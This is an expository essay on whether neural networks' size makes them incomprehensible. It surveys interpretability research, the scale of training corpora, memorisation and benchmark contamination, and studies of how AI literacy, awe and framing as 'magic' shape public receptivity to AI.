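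Nick Cammarata, who helped find the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, now thinks the field misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) proposes that most neurons whose functions seem unrelated develop in small, sensible steps. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The final neuron looks arbitrary to anyone who did not see the middle step. The toy case proves that superposition can happen, but how much large models depend on it is an open question.

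### "Grown, not built"

Nobody designed the overlapping features or the neurons that branch out over time, which would be strange choices for an engineer to make. An engineer can say exactly how an ordinary computer stores the whole number two, which is 00000010 in eight binary digits. The blog post *LLMs are weird, man* contrasts this with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The post's author cannot say how Claude represents the idea of two, and finds it remarkable that Anthropic's researchers have to reverse-engineer their own product.

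Training selects whatever helps a model predict the next token. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the example of the Golden Gate Bridge. If telling it apart from the Brooklyn Bridge improves the model's predictions, training will lead the model to represent the two bridges differently. No programmer writes a rule for either bridge or decides that the distinction matters.

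People sum this up by saying that developers grow a model rather than build it, like the tomato plant Wattenberg described. The phrase is right about the rules by which a model answers, but it understates how much developers control. They design the layers, choose the training corpus, define the error that training reduces and set the size of its steps. They can also save the parameters at any moment, repeat the training, or change a single parameter and see what happens, and a gardener can't do anything like that with a tomato plant.

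Developers' choices can also affect how readable a network is. When researchers first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata reports that after some now-standard changes to the architecture, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret, with no change to the model's size or training data. Engineers had introduced those changes to help deep layers learn, not to make them readable. The figure depends on what Cammarata counts as easy to interpret, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, some of the difficulty that people attributed to size came from the network's design.

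### How much of the difficulty is size?

Small networks help test whether size is what makes networks hard to understand, because if a small one is still baffling, something else must be the cause. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a network that adds whole numbers from 0 to 112 and wraps round at 113, as hours wrap round at 12 on a clock. In this arithmetic, 100 + 50 is 37. The network was a transformer, the type behind most language models, but with only one layer. Its dimensions imply a little over 200,000 parameters, about a millionth as many as in the 200-billion-parameter model.

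The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums climbed to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Beckmann and Queloz recount that someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

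Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network was doing. It treats each number as a turn of a dial. On a dial with 113 marks, 100 is a turn of 100/113, and a further turn of 50/113 carries the pointer past the top to 37. The network represents each turn by its sine and cosine and combines two turns, a and b, using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

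Here w is the angle the pointer moves for each unit. The network then scores every possible answer c based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

With one dial, the right answer would often score only slightly higher than a wrong one, so the network uses five dials that turn at different speeds. The slowest goes round 14 times as the numbers run from 0 to 113. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 on that dial, against 1 for the right answer, because 8 steps bring the pointer almost back to where it started. If all five dials count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong answer scores about 1.4.

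Nanda and colleagues also tested this account by removing frequencies, or dial speeds, from the network. Removing the five it used reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. They also found that the dials had formed gradually while the memorised answers were still in place, and that the sudden jump in accuracy came when weight decay, a penalty that shrinks parameters during training, removed those answers. The network did not grok without a penalty of this kind.

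Modular multiplication took longer to explain. Networks learned it, but the analysis that had worked for addition showed a mess of frequencies, which suggested that the networks used a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced the mess to the analysis. Multiplying powers of the same number means adding their exponents, so multiplication becomes addition if the numbers are listed by exponent. With wrapping at 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers used a mathematical transform suited to this ordering, they found a few clear frequencies in the same parameters.

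Working out how one small network computes its answers does not necessarily explain how the next one does. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes follow-up studies in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same addition task. The paper tries to find a more abstract procedure that all these mechanisms share.

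Henry's argument about black boxes uses the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, fewer than the 512 hidden units in the addition network. Biologists still argue over what the worm's wiring does, which is good evidence that a small number of parts does not guarantee understanding. But some of their difficulty comes from missing data. A wiring diagram does not give the strength of every connection or the activity of the living animal, whereas a researcher with a network's weights has the equivalent of both. Henry also points out that AI researchers can switch off one direction inside a model and watch the effect, which neuroscientists cannot do as cleanly.

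A larger model still takes more work to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 percent. Larger models generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

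### Whether a short description exists

The addition network replaces thousands of separate answers with one procedure. Much of the information in a language model cannot be condensed this way, because no rule generates the capital of every country. A complete account of a model that stores a million such facts would have to include them all. Beckmann and Queloz argue that even where a compact rule exists, a model may use it alongside cruder shortcuts. Quanta Magazine reports that models sometimes use different procedures for variations of the same task, for no apparent reason, and contain many independent clusters of components that do the same thing.

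Critics of Cammarata's essay expect progress to be slow. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model. Hilton's figure can only be rough, because there is no agreed unit for measuring how much of a network someone understands.

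Other researchers think that large models consist mostly of parts that people can describe and that recur across many tasks. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job. (A neuron can take positive or negative values, and each direction counts as a pole.) Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed up with more systematic tests on a related model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron they studied, which they then gave to another model as a judge.

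The judge could tell passages that strongly activated a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. That may be easy for a neuron with an unusual topic. The descriptions were also used to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which is more impressive because it would be difficult with a wrong description. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that were genuinely polysemantic. They and Cammarata work at the same company, Goodfire, so results from outside the company matter here.

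Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both of these otherwise unrelated contexts. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of sampled cases. The study also found that facts often involve many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent related concepts.

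A plausible description can still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found apparent responses to social emotions because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues point out that many interpretability methods likewise produce convincing explanations of networks with random parameters, which have not learned anything. Plausible labels are therefore weak evidence. The tests by Nanda and by Tigges provide stronger evidence because a false account would probably have failed them.

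Both camps may be right, because a description can be readable in every part and still be enormous. Describing each of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a token in 20 words would take 5.7 million words, about ten times the length of *War and Peace*. Researchers could reuse the descriptions for other tokens, but a full catalogue would need about 1.3 million entries, and it would still have to explain how the neurons affect one another.

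A question about one narrow behaviour can have a much shorter answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parent is" and "The parents are". About 200 of the model's nearly half a million neurons reproduced its preference almost perfectly when the researchers held the rest at their average values. Describing each of these neurons in 20 words would fill about ten pages, but those pages would cover only one grammatical choice in four kinds of sentence.

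## Training data larger than anyone can read

A network's parameters mean little to a reader, but the text that shaped them is mostly ordinary language. Someone who wants to know why a model can answer a question might therefore look for the answer in the training corpus. However, the corpus is too large for anyone to read in full. Research on training data, like research on parameters, is relevant to whether size makes a network incomprehensible.

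### Corpus sizes and reading time

Developers who disclose little else about their data usually publish its size. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 publicly downloadable models and groups of models, and 37 met their criterion for data size. DeepSeek trained its two V4 models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 12 trillion. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a main corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, and the developers also released the data, which is unusual.

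These totals can include the same text more than once. For example, after training on 10 trillion tokens, the Solar team applied a stricter quality filter to the same corpus and trained for another trillion tokens on what remained.

In 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, which it had trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 11.25 trillion words at 0.75 words per token. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 86,000 years to read them. Reading the larger DeepSeek model's 33 trillion tokens at the same pace would take about 188,000 years.

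Vegesna and colleagues estimate that a person learns from about 200 million tokens in a lifetime, which would make the Llama corpus 75,000 times larger. Their figure is rough, and a keen reader could far exceed it. In their lecture slides *Large Language Models* (2023), Poole and Mackworth estimate that someone who reads a 400-page book every day would need about 2,000 years to read the 570 gigabytes of text used to train GPT-3, a model from 2020. At 300 words a page and 250 words a minute, this person would read for eight hours a day. After 70 years, they would have finished less than 0.03 percent of the Llama corpus.

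### Why an answer does not reveal its origin

A subject that comes up once in every billion tokens would appear about 15,000 times in a training corpus of 15 trillion tokens, but most people would never encounter it in the 200 million tokens they might read in a lifetime. Someone who asks a chatbot how to get candle wax out of bagpipes, and receives sensible advice, may therefore assume that the corpus contained nothing like this unfamiliar question and that the model must have reasoned its way to the answer.

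This mistake could lead people to trust the model too much, because someone who credits it with reasoning may expect it to do equally well on a question that really is new. It is unclear how often people make this mistake, since research on training data has mostly examined corpora and models, not users' beliefs about them.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model copies everything it writes, which *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists as a common error. Models do sometimes reproduce training text word for word. But people who treat all output as copied will overlook new combinations of ideas, and may also fail to check for copying where it is a real risk.

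Researchers use several terms to separate these possibilities. Memorisation means a model's parameters store a piece of training text in some form. Generalisation means the model has learned a pattern that also works outside its training data. Near-duplicates are texts that differ only slightly, such as one news report under two headlines. Test contamination means the training data contain test questions or close equivalents, so a high score may reflect earlier exposure.

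A model's answer often looks the same whether the model memorized it or worked it out. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly states 2 to the power of 100. The model could have seen the 31-digit result on a web page, or it could have learned to do the arithmetic. Determining which happened requires information about the corpus or the model's internal workings.

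Even when a model's output matches text in the corpus, the model may not have memorised it. A chatbot may repeat the first sentence of a novel only because a user has just typed it in and asked it to. Short phrases can also match by chance, so researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they treat it as evidence of memorisation (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*).

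Specialists can disagree widely about how much a model has reproduced, even when they have both its output and the original text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that some models could reproduce 85 to 90 percent of certain books. Cooper disputes its measure, which counted any run of five matching words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. An ordinary phrase like "two cups on the table" could therefore count towards the total. Cooper accepts that the paper also found real reproduction, in passages hundreds of words long, but argues that the headline percentages do not measure it. A user with a single answer and no access to the corpus has much less evidence to judge by.

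### What audits of open corpora found

Researchers can search a corpus by computer if its developers release it. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an early large audit of ten corpora, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues complained that people were training models "without knowing what ideas, topics, toxicity, or personal information they contain". They found that about half of the documents in RedPajama, a corpus made to reproduce Meta's first Llama model, were exact duplicates. Another corpus contained 1.8 million copies of a notice telling visitors to register before logging in.

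Elazar and colleagues also searched four of the corpora for the questions in 82 test sets. RedPajama contained every question from COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect, but 67 of the 82 test sets did not appear in any of the four corpora. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an earlier audit of a single corpus, also reported that the overlap varied by test, from under 2 percent of the test inputs to over 50 percent.

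In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched 46 terabytes of text for material from 24 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. They cut each test item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and called the item "dirty" if at least 80 percent of its strings appeared in the text. The share of dirty items was more than trivial in 12 of the benchmarks and reached 40 percent in SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension.

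The SQuAD figure is less damaging than it sounds. For reading tests, the researchers searched only for the passages, not the questions, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia. Much of the 46 terabytes was also unfiltered web text, which developers clean before training. A more serious problem is that in a large majority of the contaminated question-and-answer items, the question appeared together with the correct answer.

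Searching for identical text misses near-duplicates. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports that exact matching had given an estimate of about 45 billion tokens of native Tamil text. Removing near-duplicates as well left only 16 to 19 billion, less than half the estimate.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for copies that share even less wording. They call a training text a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. A made-up example shows how semantic duplicates differ from the other kinds of copy. The test question is "A train leaves at 3 pm and travels for two hours. When does it arrive?"

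| Text in the corpus | Exact matching catches it | A near-duplicate filter catches it |
|---|---|---|
| A train leaves at 3 pm and travels for two hours. When does it arrive? | Yes | Yes |
| The train leaves at 3 pm and travels for two hours. When does it arrive? | No | Yes |
| A film starts at 3 o'clock and runs for 120 minutes. When does it end? | No | No |

The researchers searched a random 1 percent of Olmo 3's main training data and all the data from its later training stages. A program found the texts closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model then judged whether a selection of them were semantic duplicates. Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 76 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The MBPP result is not very surprising, because many of its problems are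 standard exercises that any programming course might include.

They also found at least 49.5 percent of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in data from a late stage of Olmo's training. Olmo's developers had reported the model's score on that benchmark, and have since corrected the error. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that they could find the overlap only because the developers were so open. Training data that other developers keep secret may contain just as many test questions.

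### What sampling and filters miss

Developers have the whole corpus, but they cannot read it either. A hundred employees, each reading eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 3,750 years to read 15 trillion tokens. People read samples and leave the rest to software.

A random sample is good for estimating common properties, such as the share of pages in English, but poor for finding rare ones. A passage that occurs once in the corpus has a 99 percent chance of being left out of a 1 percent sample. Even a passage that occurs ten times will be absent from about 90 percent of such samples. A leaked exam or a single person's medical details could easily be that rare.

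Filters check every document, but they wrongly delete some and miss others that they should delete. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical system for removing duplicates. The system first deletes identical documents, then uses short runs of tokens to group similar ones, and finally counts how many changes would turn one document into another. For some very long or repetitive material, the developers skipped the last check to save computing time. They accepted that the system would delete some documents that were not duplicates because they wanted to work quickly and catch as many copies as possible.

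Filters for test questions mostly look for shared wording, so they miss semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several published methods, including reconstructions of those that OpenAI used for GPT-4 and Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.5. No single method removed more than 6.5 percent of the confirmed duplicates. Together, the methods removed 11 percent of those for CodeForces and under 1 percent for MBPP. A language model used as the judge catches more, but it missed 30 percent of one kind of hand-labelled CodeForces duplicate.

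Developers therefore often do not know how much of a test was in their model's training data, and they tell the public even less. None of the 41 entries in Islam and Zaman's audit met the criterion for reporting this overlap, although some developers described checks on particular benchmarks.

### How much models memorise

To measure how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so if a model predicts them better than chance, it must have memorised them. The amount stored rose with the amount of training data until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.)

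At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. Spread over 15 trillion tokens, that is one bit for every 520 tokens, or roughly one bit per page of text. Such a model cannot contain a copy of its corpus, even if it stores nothing else.

The rate depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter in a different set-up, which would leave one bit for every 2,400 tokens. Both studies found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Neither tested models near the size of today's leading ones, which have more parameters per training token and so may be able to memorise a larger share of their data.

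A model can store particular texts in full even if it stores little of its training data on average. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 31 gigabytes, and a novel takes up about half a megabyte. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely, and could produce a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel from its first few words.

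Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this, but they don't always work. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that two chatbots reproduced 70 to 77 percent of the same Harry Potter novel without anyone bypassing their safeguards. Most of the paper's tests on books recovered 10 percent or less.

Researchers do not fully understand why a model memorises one text and not another. Repetition is part of the reason. Islam and Zaman cite experiments in which removing duplicates from the training data reduced memorised output. A famous novel probably appears in many copies and quotations across the web, so someone who tests a chatbot with one will see far more copying than is typical, and may see none with an obscure book.

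### Going beyond the data

The network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers is a clear case of generalisation, because the researchers knew exactly which sums it had seen and could identify the method it used. Researchers usually cannot determine exactly what a language model has seen or identify the method it used.

Spiesberger and colleagues avoided part of this problem by adding the duplicates themselves. They trained Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the questions in MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories such as murder mysteries. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent. The model had not trained on those questions, so memorising their answers cannot explain the gain. But its score on another benchmark of detective stories stayed at about 28 percent. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improved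 on new questions of the same type but not on a related test.

The evidence that the improvement was shallow is fairly weak, because random guessing on the second benchmark would score about 24 percent and the test may have been too hard to show any gain. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the score on a separate programming benchmark from 55 to 67 percent, which also suggests that the improvement was not shallow.

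In a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary training data at about the rate they had estimated for MBPP in Olmo 3's corpus. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR questions than the same models trained without the duplicates. A good benchmark score can therefore reflect practice on very similar problems, even when the exact questions are new. The researchers warn against reading this as a debunking of AI, since they do not think the benchmark gains are illusory.

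Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that more data and parameters provide "coverage and interpolation". In their view, a larger model fills in the gaps between known examples more smoothly but does not form beliefs about the world.

Unsolved mathematical problems are a hard test for any view that explains a language model's output as copying, because the training data contains no solution to copy. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and revise programs, had found a new way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers. It takes 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's well-known method from 1969.

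Copying cannot explain a new method, though the models may well have drawn on published techniques, as human mathematicians do. AlphaEvolve also used a program that scored each attempt, so the language models don't deserve all the credit. One could still call the method interpolation between known ideas, but a term that covers new mathematical results doesn't imply much of a limit on what such a system can do. The result also doesn't show where an everyday answer came from, and the advice about the bagpipes may still come entirely from a few thousand web pages about candle wax.

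## Awe, magic and what teaching people about models changes

Someone who gets good advice from a chatbot about candle wax in bagpipes, and doesn't know where the advice came from, might look for the source or might decide that the chatbot is uncanny. The second response is an example of mystification, the middle step in the supposed path from a model's size to overtrust. A theory of awe suggests why people might respond that way, and several studies have found that people who know less about AI are more likely to call it magical. There is much less evidence that they also trust it too much.

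### Vastness and a failure to fit

Much of the current research on awe starts from Keltner and Haidt (2003), *Approaching awe, a moral, spiritual, and aesthetic emotion*. They reviewed writing on awe in religion, philosophy, sociology and psychology, and concluded that in every clear case a person perceives something vast and cannot fit the experience into what they already know. They call the second condition a need for accommodation, because the person would have to change their ideas to make room for the experience. A huge supermarket car park meets only the first condition, because it is vast but familiar, and a good card trick meets only the second.

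Scientific American's *Can You Quantify Awe?* explains that the vastness that inspires awe can be conceptual. A person therefore doesn't have to see a neural network to feel awe at it. A reader who pictures San Francisco covered in sheets of numbers, and then learns that specialists cannot say what most of the numbers do, has both ingredients of awe. The network's size has mystified the reader if they then decide that it can't be explained.

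An early step in this route is weak because a large number may not feel vast, as the experiments on government spending suggested. A chatbot may instead seem vast because it can write a sonnet, translate a lease and correct a spreadsheet, and those abilities could awe a user who has never heard of parameters.

Awe also doesn't have to lead to approval. Keltner and Haidt list five further judgements that affect how pleasant the experience is: threat, beauty, exceptional ability, virtue and the supernatural. People awed by a chatbot may want to use it if they are struck by its ability, or want it switched off if they sense a threat.

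People can find a system magical and still check its answers, so mystification doesn't always lead to overtrust. In *LLMs are weird, man*, a blogger distinguishes technology that seems magical because it does amazing things from technology that seems magical because the user has no idea how it works. Language models felt magical in the second sense. The blogger couldn't explain zips either, but they didn't feel magical, because anyone who made the effort could learn how they work. The blogger also calls the models' search results "hit or miss" and describes catching a mistake by Claude, which failed to name either of the two researchers who had won both a Nobel Prize and a Turing Award. This is only one example, and such a careful blogger isn't typical of the public.

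### People who know less about AI are often keener to use it

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) report seven studies in which they mostly found that people with lower AI literacy, meaning less objective knowledge of AI, were more inclined to use it. They call this inclination receptivity. In four surveys, 64 to 74 percent of respondents predicted the opposite, that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at more knowledgeable customers.

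The first study compared 27 countries. The researchers measured literacy with an index of AI talent based on job titles, programming activity and coursework. They measured receptivity with an Ipsos poll that asked, for example, whether people agreed that AI products make their lives easier. When one country had twice the talent score of another, agreement was about 6 percentage points lower on average, or about 4 points lower after adjusting for life expectancy, education and income. This is a loose test because the index mostly describes a country's specialists, not the people who answered the poll.

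The other six studies gave individuals a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions. The last column of this table shows how much receptivity changed, on average, with five more correct answers.

| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 234 students | Willingness to use a chatbot for four writing assignments (1 to 5) | −0.25 |
| 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool over six months (1 to 5) | −0.5 |
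| 1,006 US adults, a representative sample | Preference for AI over a human for five tasks (1 to 7) | −0.5 |
| 1,000 online participants | Agreement with four favourable statements about AI products and companies (1 to 7) | −0.2 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human for 26 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.25 |
| 1,006 consumers, tasks that seem to need human traits | Preference for AI over a human for ten tasks (1 to 7) | −0.6 |
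| Same study, tasks that do not | Preference for AI over a human for ten tasks (1 to 7) | +0.4 |

These links are modest. Based on the published statistics, literacy accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in receptivity in the representative US sample, but only half a percent among the 1,000 people who rated general statements.

In the study of past AI use, the link between AI literacy and use remained after the researchers adjusted for general knowledge, gender, desire for autonomy and readiness to adopt new technology. Adjusting for general knowledge mattered because people who did well on the AI test also tended to do well on questions about history, biology, geography and literature. People with higher AI literacy were more ready to adopt technology in general, so a general dislike of technology does not explain their reluctance about AI.

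### Magic as the explanation

Tully and colleagues think that AI seems magical when it does something that appears to need a human trait. Someone who knows little about AI may assume that a program must have a sense of humour to predict which jokes people will find funny. Someone who knows more can see how the program might do this by matching patterns, and so finds it less magical.

To test this, the researchers asked the representative US sample to rate statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". People with lower literacy agreed more. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables is explained by another variable. Seeing AI as magical accounted for roughly a tenth to a third of the link between low literacy and receptivity.

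The next study, with 1,000 participants, also measured awe. The path from low literacy to receptivity through seeing AI as magical and feeling awe was about as large as the whole link between low literacy and receptivity. This is possible because less literate people also thought AI was less capable and feared it more, which worked in the opposite direction. When the researchers adjusted for both, the link became stronger.

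One of the awe statements, "I perceive vastness and I feel my jaw drop", is close to Keltner and Haidt's definition. But it was about the AI behind products and services, and participants were not asked about the size of a network. They may have had something quite different in mind, such as the number of jobs AI might change. The study therefore links low literacy to awe but doesn't show that size played any part.

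The final study is the best test of the proposed explanation because it randomly assigned people to consider one of two sets of tasks from the same ten fields. In journalism, for example, one group considered an AI that writes an opinion piece, and the other an AI that checks facts. People with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI for tasks like writing the opinion piece, but less receptive for tasks like fact-checking. They therefore weren't more receptive to AI in general and, if anything, were more cautious about using it where a wrong answer could do real harm.

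### Receptivity is not trust

The researchers measured people's literacy but did not change it, so something else, such as careless answering, could affect both literacy and receptivity. In the study of past use, the average answer was about 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone who clicked at random would average 3 and do badly on the literacy test, which would make low literacy appear to go with greater use. In most of the studies, the researchers removed people who failed attention checks, which should limit the problem. However, 42 percent of the students failed the check and were still included in the main analysis. Excluding them did not change whether the result was statistically significant.

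A greater problem for the path to overtrust is that being receptive to AI isn't the same as trusting it. A student who would let a chatbot write a poem about falling in love in Venice may not care whether the poem is any good, and a person who prefers an AI to a human may have a low opinion of the human. Only one of the four general statements mentions trust, and that is trust in companies that use AI. The study of individuals that used those statements also found the weakest association.

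The capability ratings are a closer measure of trust, but people with lower AI literacy gave AI lower ratings for tasks such as composing a song, driving a car and writing a news article. In two follow-up surveys about the 26 tasks, they did not rate AI as more capable than others did, and they considered its use less ethical. Tully and colleagues conclude that people with lower AI literacy are receptive to AI despite these opinions. They may still overtrust it, since a person can rate a system lower than others do and still overrate it. To find out, the researchers would have had to compare each person's expectations with how well an AI actually did the tasks.

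The seven studies support the claim that people who know less about AI are more likely to see it as magical. They also provide some evidence that this perception makes AI more attractive, but they do not show that it makes people trust AI too much.

### Who gains from talk of mystery

Based on their results, Tully and colleagues suggest that companies selling to less AI-literate customers may benefit from "promoting an aura of magic around AI", but they add that this is not a call to exploit those customers.

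Campolo and Crawford's *Enchanted Determinism* (2020) had already criticized this kind of promotion. People who promote AI this way claim that the technology is magical and outside current scientific knowledge, but also that it detects patterns so well that it can reveal people's identities, emotions and character. Either claim alone would invite questions, because a system nobody understands sounds risky, and people can ask to inspect an accurate calculation. Campolo and Crawford argue that the combination protects the makers, who can take credit for the accuracy and plead ignorance when something goes wrong.

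One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is a 2018 study in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used a neural network to infer sexual orientation from photographs on a dating website. The network was right 81 percent of the time for men and 71 percent for women, compared with 61 and 54 percent for human judges. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive. Campolo and Crawford object that Wang and Kosinski offered accuracy figures in place of an explanation. The network could instead have picked up on how people chose to present themselves on the site.

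Campolo and Crawford think this is more than marketing. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called the success of deep learning "a kind of magic", and François Chollet, then at Google, who complained of "folklore and magic spells" in how researchers adjust their algorithms. Thomasen and Kellen (2025), in *Smoke & Mirrors*, a law article that takes up the critique, put more weight on strategy, describing how claims of magic can help developers avoid legal or moral responsibility.

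The critique rests on quotations and case studies, which show that people talk this way but not how much it affects their audience. Courts do not always accept that a company is separate from its software. Lin recounts *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be responsible for it. That defence was a similar attempt to distance a company from its product, though it did not appeal to mystery.

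Developers can also fairly reply that the statement "nobody fully understands this" is accurate. Campolo and Crawford themselves describe a lack of theory explaining why deep learning works so well. The disagreement is over what the statement excuses. A company that screens job applicants with a neural network may be unable to say why the network rejected a particular applicant, but the company can count how many women the network rejected, and it chose to use the network.

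### "Just statistics"

People who dislike talk of magic sometimes overcorrect and dismiss language models as "just statistics" or "glorified autocomplete". Campolo and Crawford come close to this when they discuss AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A reporter had called one of its moves beautiful and written of machines capable of genius. They answer that the program had trained on a massive set of past games and was doing mathematical optimisation.

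This account leaves out why the move was surprising. Lin explains that AlphaGo also learned by playing against itself, which led it to parts of the game that people had largely not explored. Professional players later adopted the move. Neither account involves magic, but a reader who knows only about the earlier games might expect the program to repeat what people had already done.

Lin's objection to "just next-token predictors" is similar. The phrase accurately describes how a language model produces text, but it misleads people who take it as a full account of a product built around the model. GeneGPT, for example, gave a language model access to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genetics benchmark, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. The model was still predicting tokens, but some of those tokens formed database queries, and the results were added to the text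 it used for its next prediction.

Some of these slogans began as more careful arguments. According to Lin, "stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of the size of models, the sources of their data and the harms of human-like synthetic text. The claim that models combine words without reference to meaning was only part of that critique.

The blogger who wrote about magic also objects to the word "just", and relates the problem to scale. Few people would guess that natural selection could produce a human being, because nobody has a feel for the length of time involved. The blogger borrows another example from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, in which a critic waves a magnet about, sees no light, and wrongly concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic. The test fails because a hand cannot move the magnet anywhere near fast enough to produce visible light.

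The 26-parameter rain network cannot write a sentence. Someone who has seen how it works, but has no sense of how much larger a network with trillions of parameters is, may expect little more from a language model. Failing to grasp a network's size can therefore lead people to underrate it as well as to see it as mysterious.

### Human-like wording

Many critics worry about another kind of misleading language, which describes models as though they were people. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording affects what people believe. They asked Americans about AI, gave them seven or eight pages of articles to read, and then asked about the same topics again. The analysis covered 815 people who passed a reading test.

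Four of the five groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch. The researchers edited each set of articles into a human-like version and a plain one. In the human-like version, models "behave in ways" that contradict mathematical theories, while in the plain version they "exhibit patterns" that challenge those theories.

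The researchers compared the versions on 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. They measured the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means that the results were five times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other. For language models alone, it favoured no effect for seven outcomes and was inconclusive for five. There was weak evidence of an effect on the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers.

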